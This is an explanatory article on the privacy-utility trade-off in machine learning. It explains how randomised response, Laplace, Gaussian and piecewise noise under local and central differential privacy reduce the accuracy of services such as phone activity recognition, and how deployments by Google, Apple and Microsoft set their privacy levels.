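# How distorting user data for privacy lowers the prediction accuracy of machine-learning services

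## What is distorted and how the loss is measured

Many online services make predictions by finding patterns in data their users supply. A keyboard app, for example, learns from earlier typing which word is likely to come next. Such data can reveal a lot about users. One way to protect their privacy is to distort the data deliberately, for instance by adding random noise to a measurement or replacing an exact birth date with a range of years. Distortion hides individual values but also obscures the patterns the service relies on, so its predictions become less accurate. Researchers call this the privacy-utility trade-off. Much of their work uses differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy protection that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006.

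How much worse the predictions get depends partly on the measures used. Privacy and prediction quality each have several measures, and the same distortion can look mild on one and severe on another.

### From phone sensor to prediction

A good running example is activity recognition, in which a service uses a phone's motion sensors to work out whether the owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010) built an early version, described in *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*. They asked 29 volunteers to carry an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while walking, jogging, going up and down stairs, sitting and standing. The phone recorded acceleration along three axes 20 times a second, together with a label for the activity. The researchers cut the recordings into 10-second windows and summarised each window as 43 numbers, such as the average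 acceleration on each axis and the time between peaks. This produced 4,526 labelled records. A learning algorithm then used the records to build a model, a rule that takes the 43 numbers for a new window and returns an activity. One model, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers), classified 85.1% of the windows correctly.

Once the model exists, users send it queries. *C-AAE* (Fujimoto, Nakamura and Arakawa, 2025) describes how a recent design handles a query. The phone collects a few seconds of readings, processes them and sends them to a server. A model on the server predicts the user's activity. The server stores the data and the prediction, and returns the prediction to the phone.

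People move in characteristic ways, so the same readings can also reveal who is carrying the phone. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a model to identify the person instead of the activity. It scored 0.990 out of a possible 1 on recordings of nine people who wore sensors on the hand, chest and ankle.

Distorting either the training records or the query can protect users of such a service. If the volunteers distort their windows before handing them over, the algorithm learns from wrong numbers, and everybody who later uses the model gets worse predictions. If a user distorts the window that goes to the server, the model may have learned from clean data, but it predicts from slightly wrong input, and only that user gets worse predictions. A service can have both problems at once.

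### Kinds of distortion

Adding noise means adding a random number to each true reading. For example, Abu Alsheikh, Jiao and colleagues (2017) added noise drawn from a bell curve to acceleration data in *The Accuracy-Privacy Tradeoff of Mobile Crowdsensing*. With random replacement, which suits categories better than numbers, a phone that should report "sitting" sometimes reports "jogging" instead. Coarsening replaces an exact value with a vaguer one, such as a date with a range of dates, and suppression deletes the value.

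Coarsening and suppression often serve to achieve k-anonymity, which means that each person in a dataset is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, someone who knows a person's gender and birth date can narrow the search to five records at best. But k-anonymity is known to fail when the matching records share the same sensitive value. If all the users from one zip code have the same disease, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the dataset also knows the diagnosis, however large k is.

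Mixing combines true and noisy records. In the scheme Abu Alsheikh, Niyato and colleagues (2017) describe in *Privacy Management and Optimal Pricing in People-Centric Sensing*, each participant sends a noisy record with probability r, called the mixing probability, and the true record with probability 1 − r.

### Local differential privacy

None of these recipes comes with a measure of how much an observer can still learn. Differential privacy supplies one. In its local form, each person's device randomises the data before they leave the device, so the service never sees the true values. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Epsilon*, give the standard definition. A randomising method M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every possible output y,

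Pr(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) = y)

Any true value could have produced the output a device sends, and no value makes that output more than e^ε times as likely as another value does. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The probabilities of the same output under two different true values can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 20 at ε = 3.

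For example, a phone might report only whether its owner is sitting, sending the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A report of "sitting" is then three times as likely from an owner who is sitting as from one who is not, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. An observer who thought the odds that the owner was sitting were even would put them at three to one after that report. One report can change the odds by at most a factor of three, whatever else the observer knows.

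A continuous sensor reading takes any one exact value with probability zero, so *Certifiably Optimal Mechanisms for Numerical Data under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) states the same inequality for sets of outputs, such as "a reading between 9 and 10", instead of single outputs.

Google's Chrome browser, Apple's operating systems and Windows 10 have all used local differential privacy to collect statistics. Its privacy parameter, ε, is only a worst-case limit on leakage. Gonze and colleagues point out that two methods with the same ε can leak quite different amounts to a realistic attacker, such as one who tries to guess each person's true value from a single report.

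### Central differential privacy

The central form starts from a different assumption about trust. Here a trusted holder, such as the company that runs the service, keeps everybody's true data and adds noise to whatever it computes from them. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, state the condition for two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results:

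Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is now the whole computation, such as training the activity model, and its output is the trained model. The inequality means that changing or removing one record would have produced much the same model.

The extra term δ (delta) is roughly the probability that the ε limit does not hold. To offer real protection, δ must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of users. A company that picked one user at random and published all of that person's data would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, because each user would have only a 1/n chance of exposure. The local form also has a version with δ. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) covers both forms with a single definition, in which the local form compares any two possible inputs from one person and the central form compares two neighbouring databases.

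Central and local differential privacy differ in practice in who can still see the true data. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that central differential privacy protects people against whoever receives the results, but not against the data holder or hackers who break into the server. Local differential privacy protects against the holder too, and hackers would find only noisy data. In the activity service, central protection of the training records does not protect a user who sends a query, because the server receives that window undistorted.

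People who hand over data may not know which kind of protection they are getting. According to *Models Matter*, existing explanations of differential privacy fail to give them accurate expectations, because the right expectations depend on whether the system is local or central.

Local protection lowers accuracy more than protection by a trusted data holder. A trusted holder can add noise once, to the final result, but under local protection each person adds enough noise to hide their own data, so the total is much larger. NIST cites Apple's emoji statistics as an example, which are useful only for the most popular emojis, and adds that machine-learning systems typically do not use local protection. Researchers have still tried it for machine learning, and much of the evidence on lost accuracy comes from their attempts.

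Both forms also leave open what counts as one "record". OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source project for differential privacy software, illustrates this with taxi trips. If a person takes up to ten trips, hiding any single trip takes a tenth of the noise needed to hide the person, at the same ε. In the phone data of Kwapisz and colleagues, each volunteer contributed between 60 and 273 windows. The ε values of separate records add up, so ε = 1 for each window guarantees only ε = 60 to 273 for the person, which is practically no protection. The ε values of successive queries add up too, and a phone that sends a window every ten seconds sends 360 an hour.

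### Accuracy, error and chance

When a service predicts a category, the usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. When it predicts a number, such as the calories somebody burned on a walk, the usual measure is root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 calories average 20, but their root-mean-square error is about 26.5.

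Accuracy loss is the share of the undistorted model's accuracy that distortion removes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the drop is 18 percentage points and the accuracy loss is 18/90, or 20%. An error in the undistorted accuracy therefore makes the calculated loss wrong too. Kwapisz and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91.7% for their best model, a neural network, but its results for the six activities, weighted by the number of windows, average about 85%. The overall figure looks like a copying error, since 91.7% is also the model's result for walking. If distortion lowered the model's accuracy to 70%, the calculated loss would be 24% using the published figure and 18% using the corrected one.

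Accuracy also means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the data. A service that is right 60% of the time is hardly worth running if it only has to tell "moving" from "still" and both are equally common, because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The same accuracy is impressive if the service has to pick one of 50 equally common activities, because a guess would be right 2% of the time.

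The severity of an accuracy loss also depends on the number of classes. If distortion lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% in both a two-class service and a 50-class service, each loses one third of its accuracy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the two-class service, so that service has lost 30 of its 40 points above chance, or three quarters. In the 50-class service, guessing would be right 2% of the time, so the same drop removes 30 of 88 points, or about a third.

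When some classes are more common than others, the chance level is higher than one divided by the number of classes. In the phone data, which has six activities, 37.2% of the windows were walking. A model that always predicts walking is therefore right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 17% (1/6) if the activities were equally common, and a distorted model with 40% accuracy has learned almost nothing. For numerical predictions, the corresponding baseline is to predict the average every time, which gives a root-mean-square error equal to the standard deviation of the true values.

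Some researchers report F1 instead of accuracy. For an activity such as sitting, F1 combines the share of windows labelled "sitting" that really were sitting with the share of sitting windows that the model found. Averaging F1 over the activities gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. In the experiment of Fujimoto and colleagues on 24 people and six activities, mean F1 fell from 0.903 without noise to 0.755 at a nominal ε of 1 and 0.230 at a nominal ε of 0.1. A mean F1 of 0.230 is not equivalent to 23% accuracy and is not comparable with a chance level for accuracy, because always answering "walking" in the older phone data gives 37.2% accuracy but a mean F1 of only about 0.09.

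### Three scales for privacy

Studies of this trade-off measure privacy on one of three scales, which are the privacy parameter ε, the variance of the added noise, and the mixing probability r. More privacy means a smaller ε but a larger variance or r. Two 2017 studies by Abu Alsheikh and colleagues both predict the same six activities from phone accelerometers. The crowdsensing study starts from 92.5% accuracy on undistorted data and defines the privacy level as the variance of the noise. The pricing study trains on 23,072 windows, tests on 5,768, and defines the privacy level as r, so a level of 0.5 in one study is not comparable to 0.5 in the other.

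The effect of a given noise variance depends on the units of the data. For acceleration measured in metres per second squared, a variance of 1 means typical noise of about a tenth of the Earth's gravity. If the same readings are in multiples of gravity, a variance of 1 means typical noise as large as gravity itself, and an observer would learn far less from them.

The mixing probability r is even harder to translate into a differential-privacy guarantee. At r = 0.5, half of the records reach the service unchanged. For continuous readings, no finite ε describes this, because a true record comes out unchanged with probability 1/2, while a different person's reading would almost never produce that exact value. Meeting the definition would require a δ of at least 0.5, which lets the guarantee fail half the time and makes it too weak to be useful. Even at r = 1, the guarantee depends on how strong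 the noise is.

Studies that report ε are easier to compare, but the same ε can mean different things. The guarantee may be local or central, and it may protect a person or a single window. The noise may also be too small for the stated ε. Fujimoto and colleagues set their noise by a formula that assumes any two inputs differ by at most 1 in total. A window contains hundreds of readings, so the true ε is higher than the stated one unless something else keeps the inputs that close together. Because the lack of standards makes it hard for organisations to judge vendors' guarantees, NIST released draft guidelines for evaluating such claims in December 2023 and has since finalised them.

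## How much noise a given privacy level requires

Once a service chooses a value of ε, simple formulas give the amount of distortion its users' data needs. The amount depends on the type of data and the distortion method, and it rises steeply if each person reports many values or reports often.

### Yes-or-no answers and categories

The oldest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains a version with coins. The respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. On average three quarters of the answers are true, as in the earlier example of a phone reporting whether its owner is sitting, so ε is again about 1.1.

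Other odds give other privacy levels. If p is the probability of a true answer, "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no". Setting this ratio equal to e^ε gives

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

People therefore answer truthfully with probability 0.525 at ε = 0.1, 0.731 at ε = 1 and 0.953 at ε = 3. At ε = 0.1, a single answer is barely more informative than a coin toss.

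The service can still estimate the true share of "yes" answers in a large group, because it knows p and can correct for the distortion. In the coin version, if a share Y of the answers is "yes", the estimated true share is 2(Y − 0.25), so if 40% of the answers are "yes", the estimate is 30%. For other values of p, the service subtracts 1 − p from Y and divides by 2p − 1. This correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error, about twofold at ε = 1 and twentyfold at ε = 0.1. In a survey of 10,000 people whose true answers split about evenly, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.5 percentage points without distortion, 0.6 at ε = 3, 1.1 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1.

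With k options instead of two, a person reports the true one with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. For the six activities in the phone data, a person reports the true label 80% of the time at ε = 3, 35% at ε = 1 and 18% at ε = 0.1, barely above the chance level of 17%.

The formula above works poorly for long lists. Apple wanted to count the use of 2,600 emojis at ε = 4, and under that formula a phone would report the right emoji only 2% of the time. Apple's 2017 article *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a different method. The phone converts the emoji into a row of 1,024 bits, all 0 except for a single 1, and then flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). The exponent is ε/2 because the rows for two emojis can differ in two bits. At ε = 4 the phone flips about 12% of the bits, so the true 1 usually remains, along with about 120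 false 1s. The false 1s are spread evenly across the row, so Apple can subtract them when it adds up millions of reports.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

The classic way to protect numerical data is to add Laplace noise. Its probability density peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e over each fixed distance from the peak, called the scale. If the scale is the range of possible values divided by ε, moving the true value from one end of the range to the other changes the density of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

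The standard deviation of Laplace noise is 1.41 times its scale, so at ε = 1, a value between 0 and 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, more than the value's whole range. A true value of 0.5 could easily be reported as 1.6 or −0.7. The phone may cut such outputs back to 1 or 0 without weakening the privacy guarantee, but about 60% of the reports from people at 0.5 would then be exactly 0 or 1. The average over 10,000 people is still accurate, with a standard error from the noise of only 0.014 if the phones don't cut the outputs back.

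The range must be fixed in advance and cover rare extremes as well as ordinary values. If a phone's acceleration readings can run from −20 to 20 metres per second squared, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 57, almost six times the Earth's gravity. A narrower range needs less noise, but the phone must clip any reading outside it.

Gaussian noise cannot satisfy ε-local differential privacy for any finite ε. In the tails, the ratio between the heights of the bell curves around two different true values grows without limit, so a few extreme outputs would reveal too much. The guarantee therefore needs the extra term δ to allow for those outputs. The standard formula, valid for ε up to 1, sets the standard deviation to the range times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a value between 0 and 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 5.3, nearly four times as much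 as with Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single number, but it does better with many features.

### Piecewise mechanisms

Laplace noise has no upper limit, and its occasional huge values inflate the variance. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy*, designed a piecewise mechanism that keeps every output within fixed bounds. It works as follows for a true value between −1 and 1 at ε = 1:

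1. The possible outputs run from −4.08 to 4.08.
2. The phone marks out a window of width 3.08 within them, whose position depends on the true value. For a true value of 0 the window runs from −1.54 to 1.54, and for a true value of 1 it runs from 1 to 4.08.
3. With probability 0.62, the phone sends a random number from inside the window. Otherwise it sends one from outside.

Any output inside the window is e^ε times as likely as any output outside it, the largest ratio the definition allows. Outputs can fall outside the original range so that they average out to the true value.

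An older method by John Duchi and colleagues has only two possible outputs, which are ±2.16 at ε = 1. The higher the true value, the more likely the positive one. Wang and colleagues also built a hybrid that picks at random between this method and the piecewise one. Their formulas, converted to a value between 0 and 1, give the following standard deviations at the true value where each method does worst:

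| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 14.1 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| Two outputs | 10.0 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Piecewise | 11.5 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 10.0 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

A better method removes around a quarter of the noise at ε = 1 and somewhat more at the other two levels. This reduction is useful, but at ε = 1 even the hybrid's noise is larger than the range of the data, and at ε = 0.1 it is ten times larger.

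Standard deviation matters most for averages. For a single query, it may matter more how often the distorted value lands close to the true one. Zheng (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, calculated the probability that a value on a scale from 0 to 1 stays within 0.3 of the truth at ε = 2. It is 0.46 with Laplace noise, 0.63 with randomised response over 100 evenly spaced values, and 0.86 with a piecewise mechanism whose output always stays between 0 and 1. The version by Wang and colleagues, which has a wider output range, would reach about 0.73 for a true value in the middle. However, keeping the output between 0 and 1 biases averages over many people, because the distorted value for someone whose true value is 1 can be too low but never too high.

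### The cost of many features

Few services can predict much from one number. Each record in the phone data has 43 numbers, and when numbers are distorted separately, their ε values add up. Keeping the total at ε leaves only ε/d for each of a person's d features.

*Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (Qin and Bai, 2026) gives the resulting Laplace scale as the number of features, d, times their range, divided by ε. With 50 features between 0 and 1 and a total ε of 1, each feature receives noise of scale 50, which has a standard deviation of about 71. If the features are yes-or-no answers instead, each gets ε = 0.02 and the true answer is reported 50.5% of the time, barely more often than with random guessing. If the label is also sensitive, it needs part of the privacy budget, which leaves less for the features.

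Gaussian noise grows more slowly with the number of features than Laplace noise does. It depends on the straight-line distance between two records, which for 50 features between 0 and 1 is at most √50, or about 7, instead of 50. With the same δ of one in a million, each feature gets noise with a standard deviation of 37, which is about half as much as with Laplace noise but still far more than the feature's maximum value of 1. At ε = 1, Gaussian noise is the better choice for about 15 features or more.

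Alternatively, each person can pick one of the 50 features at random, use the whole ε on it and send nothing about the other 49. With 10,000 people, the service gets about 200 reports on each feature, with a noise scale of 1 instead of 50. The standard error of a feature's average is then about 0.1, compared with 0.7 if everyone splits ε over all 50. In general, the error from noise grows with the square root of d instead of d. Wang and colleagues worked out how many features each person should report to keep the worst-case variance low. Their rule is one feature if ε is below 5, two once it reaches 5, and one more for each further 2.5.

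When each person reports only one feature, the service can learn each feature's average but never sees two features of the same person together. Many predictions depend on such combinations. Knowing only that a phone is level, or only that it is still, leaves several activities possible, and telling some of them apart requires both facts. The service also loses the link between a feature and the label unless people report the label too. Qin and Bai cite both this missing information and the shrinking privacy budget for each feature as reasons why learning under local privacy is hard. Reporting one feature is hardly an option for a user who sends a query, because a model trained on 43 numbers would have to guess the other 42.

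Splitting is not always necessary. If the features cannot all be large at once, the total leakage may stay small however many there are. For example, Microsoft collects the time each user spends in various Windows apps over six hours, and these times cannot add up to more than six hours. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) uses this constraint to prove a limit on the total leakage that does not depend on the number of apps. If each app's time is reported with parameter ε, the total for all the apps is at most ε + e^ε − 1.

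### Repeated reports

Suppose someone answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times with the two coins, and 75 of the answers are "yes". Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that the probability that the true answer is "no" is about 10^−24. Each answer is deniable on its own, but averaging many answers cancels out the random errors and reveals the true answer.

The ε values of successive reports add up, so keeping the total fixed means dividing it among the reports. If a value doesn't change, reporting it once with the full ε is more accurate than reporting it repeatedly. Ten reports at ε/10 each carry ten times the Laplace noise, and averaging them reduces the noise by only about a factor of three. Training has the same problem, because many algorithms go through the data repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that if each person contributes m times, groups must be m² times as large for the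 same noise, and concluded that it is best to ask each person only once.

Another remedy is memoisation, in which the device distorts a value once, stores the result and sends the same distorted answer every time. Repeated reports then reveal nothing more about the value. Google's RAPPOR system adds a second layer of noise to each report, because the stored answer could otherwise be used to track the device.

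Memoisation works poorly for values that keep changing, since each new value needs a new random answer. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of age reported in days. To handle small changes, Ding and colleagues have each device round app use to one of a few levels and store a distorted answer for each level, so someone whose use varies only slightly keeps sending the same answer. A random offset on each device determines whether it rounds up or down, which keeps the average over all users correct. The protection is weaker than ordinary ε-local differential privacy, because a change in the answer reveals that the user's behaviour changed. For each of the two apps studied, more than 2 million of 3 million users showed the same pattern of constant use over 31 days, which made them hard to tell apart. Between 1% and 5% had patterns that at most one other user shared. Memoisation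 and rounding would help activity recognition little, since a moving phone hardly ever records the same window twice.

### Values of ε in use

Published values of ε for a single report range from about 0.5 to 4 in the systems of Google, Microsoft and Apple, which mostly estimate counts and averages over very large groups.

Google's Chrome browser used RAPPOR to find out which homepages people had, partly to detect malicious software that changes them. Erlingsson and colleagues give ε = 0.5343 for a single report. For any number of reports on an unchanged homepage, their formula limits ε to 2h ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)), where h is the number of bits that represent a homepage and f is the share of bits the browser replaces at random before storing them. With h = 2 and f = 0.75, the limit is about 2.04. Because of the noise, even with about 14 million respondents, Google could identify a homepage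 only if more than roughly 14,000 of them used it. Chrome has since dropped RAPPOR. In July 2018, for example, Kochi deleted the part that covered two web features because Chrome was by then measuring them with another system (*Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, 2018).

Microsoft began collecting app usage data with Windows 10 in 2017. Devices report every six hours with ε = 1, flipping the stored answer with probability 0.2 before sending it. Ding and colleagues state that the extra flipping lowers ε to 0.686 for one app and 1.672 for all apps combined. Their own formulas give 0.57 and 1.34 for these settings, so a single round seems to protect users slightly better than they claim. The system still appears to be in use.

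Apple's values are higher. Its system overview, *Differential Privacy*, lists ε = 4 per report for emojis, typing suggestions, search hints and two kinds of Safari data, and ε = 2 for the types of health data people edit. At ε = 4, one report can change an observer's odds by a factor of 55. Apple allows one or two reports a day for each use, so typing suggestions can reach ε = 8 a day.

These daily totals have drawn criticism. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined the code of an earlier version. They found an ε of only 1 or 2 per report, but a permitted total of 16 a day across four uses, which corresponds to a factor of almost nine million. The allowance renewed daily, so the total over time had no limit. Apple replies that it attaches no identifiers to the reports, discards IP addresses and separates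 the records, so nobody can link one person's reports. If that is true, the daily totals greatly overstate the practical risk. But users must then trust Apple to handle the records as promised, which local differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Apple still uses its system, including for new purposes such as Genmoji, its AI-generated emojis. In 2025 Apple described how phones whose owners have opted in send noisy answers about their Genmoji requests. Apple sets the noise so that a phrase becomes visible only after hundreds of people have used it, but the description doesn't give a value for ε.

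## How noisy training data weaken the learned model

Noise in the training data harms a model by adding bias and variance. Bias is error in a consistent direction that remains however many records the service collects. Variance is random error that differs from one training set to the next and shrinks as records accumulate. Noise in the inputs, such as the 43 numbers that summarise a window of phone readings, causes both, while noise in the labels often causes only variance.

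### Noisy inputs and attenuation

The simplest case is a straight line that predicts a number y from one input x. The usual fitting method, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of x and y (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of x. Suppose each person adds independent noise with variance σ² to x before sending it. The noise has nothing to do with y, so on average the covariance stays the same. The variance of the input, however, rises from V(x) to V(x) + σ². The learned slope is therefore the true slope multiplied by

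V(x) / (V(x) + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinking towards zero "attenuation". More records don't remove the bias, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. Noise in y, by contrast, leaves the estimated slope correct on average and only increases its variance.

*Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (Gong, 2020) gives a formula for how the noise added for differential privacy biases the slope of a regression line, and shows that it biases the intercept too. In Gong's simulation, the true line is y = 4x − 5, and x is a count with a mean and variance of 10. Laplace noise at ε = 0.25 has a variance of 32, so with plenty of data the learned line would be about y = 0.95x + 25.5. Gong drew ten pairs of values and repeatedly added noise to them. The 95% confidence regions from ordinary regression rarely contained the true line. An analysis that accounted for the noise located the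 line better, but its regions were wider.

Attenuation is severe at the privacy levels discussed so far. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a variance of 2. The learned slope is then 4% of the true one, compared with 27% at ε = 3. If 50 features share a total ε of 1, each slope shrinks to less than 0.002% of its true value, and the model predicts almost the same number for everyone.

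How much this matters depends on the queries. Take y = 2x plus a random error, where x averages zero and V(x) = σ² = 1. The learned slope is 1. If a user sends the true x, the model predicts x where the best prediction is 2x, and the squared difference averages 1. If the query carries noise u of the same strength as the training data, the model predicts x + u and misses 2x by x − u, which gives an average squared error of 2. The true slope would do worse on such a query. It would predict 2x + 2u, and its error of 2u averages 4 when squared. The following table gives the mean squared error that each slope adds to the unavoidable random error in y:

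| Slope | Clean queries | Noisy queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predict the average) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (learned from noisy data) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (true slope) | 0 | 4 |

When queries are noisy, predicting with the true slope is no more accurate than ignoring the query, and a slope of 1 is the most accurate. A service that knows the noise variance σ² can correct the attenuation, but in this example it should do so only if its users send clean queries.

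With several inputs, noise in one feature also distorts the slopes of others. Suppose y depends only on the first of two features, again with a slope of 2. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If noise with a variance of 1 affects only the first feature, least squares gives it a slope of 0.86 and the second a slope of 0.57, because the model partly uses the second feature in place of the noisy one.

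### Flipped labels

Now suppose people send true inputs but use randomised response for a yes-or-no label, such as whether they were moving, and report the true label with probability q. Among windows with the same feature values, some share is truly "moving". *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives a formula for the share after flipping, which in terms of q is

noisy share = (2q − 1) · true share + (1 − q)

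The noise leaves a share of one half unchanged and moves every other share towards one half without crossing it. The most accurate rule is to answer "moving" wherever the share exceeds one half, so the ideal decision boundary stays in place. However, the signal, which is the share's distance from one half, is multiplied by 2q − 1. At ε = 1 this factor is 0.46, so a true share of 60% becomes 54.6%.

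Flipping labels weakens the signal in the training data, so the service is more likely to learn the wrong answer. Suppose it has 100 windows with similar features, and the true probability of "moving" is 60%. The majority of the true labels will be "not moving" about 2% of the time. With labels flipped at ε = 1, the majority will be "not moving" 18% of the time, and the service needs about 470 windows to bring that back to 2%. Random error falls with the square root of the number of records, so the service needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many records to make up for the weaker signal, where q is the probability that a label is left unflipped. That is 1.2 times as many at ε = 3, 4.7 at ε = 1, 17 at ε = 0.5 and 400 at ε = 0.1.

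These multiples apply to close cases. When 90% of the windows are truly "moving", the multiple at ε = 1 is about 11, because the labels were nearly uniform before flipping added noise. But such clear cases need few records without flipping.

Because the signal is weaker, a service that tests its model only on noisy labels will also underestimate how far the model falls short of the ideal. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) bounds the shortfall on true labels using the shortfall on noisy ones. With uniform flipping, the bound is the noisy shortfall divided by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a label is left unchanged. At ε = 1, a model that is one percentage point worse than the ideal at predicting noisy labels can be 2.2 points worse at predicting true ones.

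An unchanged ideal boundary is useful only if the learning algorithm finds it. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that flipping labels does not change the decisions of the mean classifier, which compares a new record with the average record of each class, because flipping multiplies the classifier's weights by 2q − 1. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that deep neural networks with enough data approach the best possible accuracy in a two-class problem, provided that fewer than half the labels are wrong. With more classes, the true label must remain more likely than any other. Randomised response meets this condition at every ε above zero, because it makes the true label e^ε times as likely as each alternative.

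A more general guarantee depends on the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, which training minimises. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for all possible labels add up to the same total whatever the model predicts. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, with a symmetric loss and unlimited data, the best model for the flipped labels is also the best for the true ones. All these guarantees concern very large datasets, so the extra variance still reduces accuracy for a service with limited data.

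They also require flips to be equally likely in both directions. Suppose 40% of "sitting" labels turn into "moving" but no "moving" label turns into "sitting". The service then receives a majority of "sitting" labels only where their true share exceeds 83%. Below that share, a model that predicts the majority label will predict "moving", a bias that more data won't remove.

### Effective sample size

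A million labels randomly flipped at ε = 1 give about the same precision as 214,000 true labels, because it takes 4.7 of these noisy labels to match one true label. This equivalent number of true labels is called the effective sample size.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, proved that local differential privacy imposes such a reduction on a broad class of estimation problems, whatever method the service uses. For a single quantity, such as an average, n records act like at most about nε² true ones. For many problems with d dimensions, the effective sample size is about

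nε² / d

The division by d fits the earlier example in which each person reports only one of 50 features. With a million records, ε = 0.5 and d = 50, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.25 / 50, or 5,000 records. Random errors are then about 14 times as large as with a million clean records.

The formula nε² gives only an order of magnitude, because it ignores constant factors. For flipped labels, 2q − 1 is close to ε/2 when ε is small, so the effective sample size is about nε²/4. A million noisy labels at ε = 0.5 are therefore about as informative as 60,000 true ones, whereas the formula gives 250,000. The formula also applies only when ε is below about 1. At ε = 3, it would wrongly count each noisy record as nine true ones.

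The formula also assumes the best available method. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016), a later version of the work by the same researchers, estimated what proportion of people used various drugs. The optimal method had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise at the same ε. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records, using Laplace noise instead increased it about as much as discarding four fifths of the data would have.

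### Where the simple rule fails

The 2013 work already contained an exception to the simple rule. If the data have no fixed range and the service knows only that their variance is at most 1, the squared error of an estimated average is proportional to 1/√(nε²). With a million records at ε = 0.5, that is 0.002, the error that about 500 undistorted records would give, compared with 250,000 under the simple rule.

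Flexible models are another exception. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, studied learning when the service assumes little more than that the outcome changes smoothly with the inputs. If people randomise only their labels, and the labels have a limited range, n becomes nε² and the error falls with additional data as fast as before. If they randomise the features too, the error falls more slowly, as though there were twice as many features. For example, when a service predicts a number from ten features and the outcome can change only at a limited rate, their formulas imply that halving the squared error takes 64 times as many records if only the labels are noisy, and 2,048 times as many if the features are noisy too. With noisy features, the number of noisy records needed to match each true one therefore grows with the size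 of the dataset.

Under central differential privacy, where a trusted party holds the data, learning does not slow in this way. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the features unprotected in this setting reduces the error by only a constant factor. The error due to privacy also shrinks faster than the ordinary learning error as the dataset grows, so it hardly matters in a large enough one.

Rare categories cause a different problem, which Issartel (2026) analysed for entropy in *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*. Entropy measures how evenly a population spreads over a set of categories, and many decision-tree algorithms use it to choose their tests. Without privacy, the squared error of an entropy estimate from a large sample of size n is about 1/n, so the simple rule predicts 1/(nε²) with privacy. Issartel proved that with S categories the error is about S²/(nε²),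 apart from logarithmic factors, which for 100 categories is 10,000 times the prediction.

Privacy noise hides rare categories because it doesn't shrink with a category's share of the data. Without it, the random error in an estimated share does shrink with the share, so a million records can reveal categories with a share of roughly one in a million. Laplace noise adds an error of about 1/√(nε²) to every share, where n is the number of records and ε is the privacy parameter. For a million records and ε = 0.5, this error is about 0.002, so categories much rarer than one in 500 can't be distinguished from the noise. One such category may matter little, but many together can make up a large part of the population.

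The rule also depends on the definition of privacy. In *Faster Learning under Relaxed Local Differential Privacy*, Butucea, Tang and Taupin (2026) let a change in a person's true value change the probability of any set of outputs by at most α. The standard definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. Under the relaxed definition, the error in estimating how common values near a given point are depends on nα instead of nα². At α = 0.1, nα is a tenth of n, while nα² is a hundredth.

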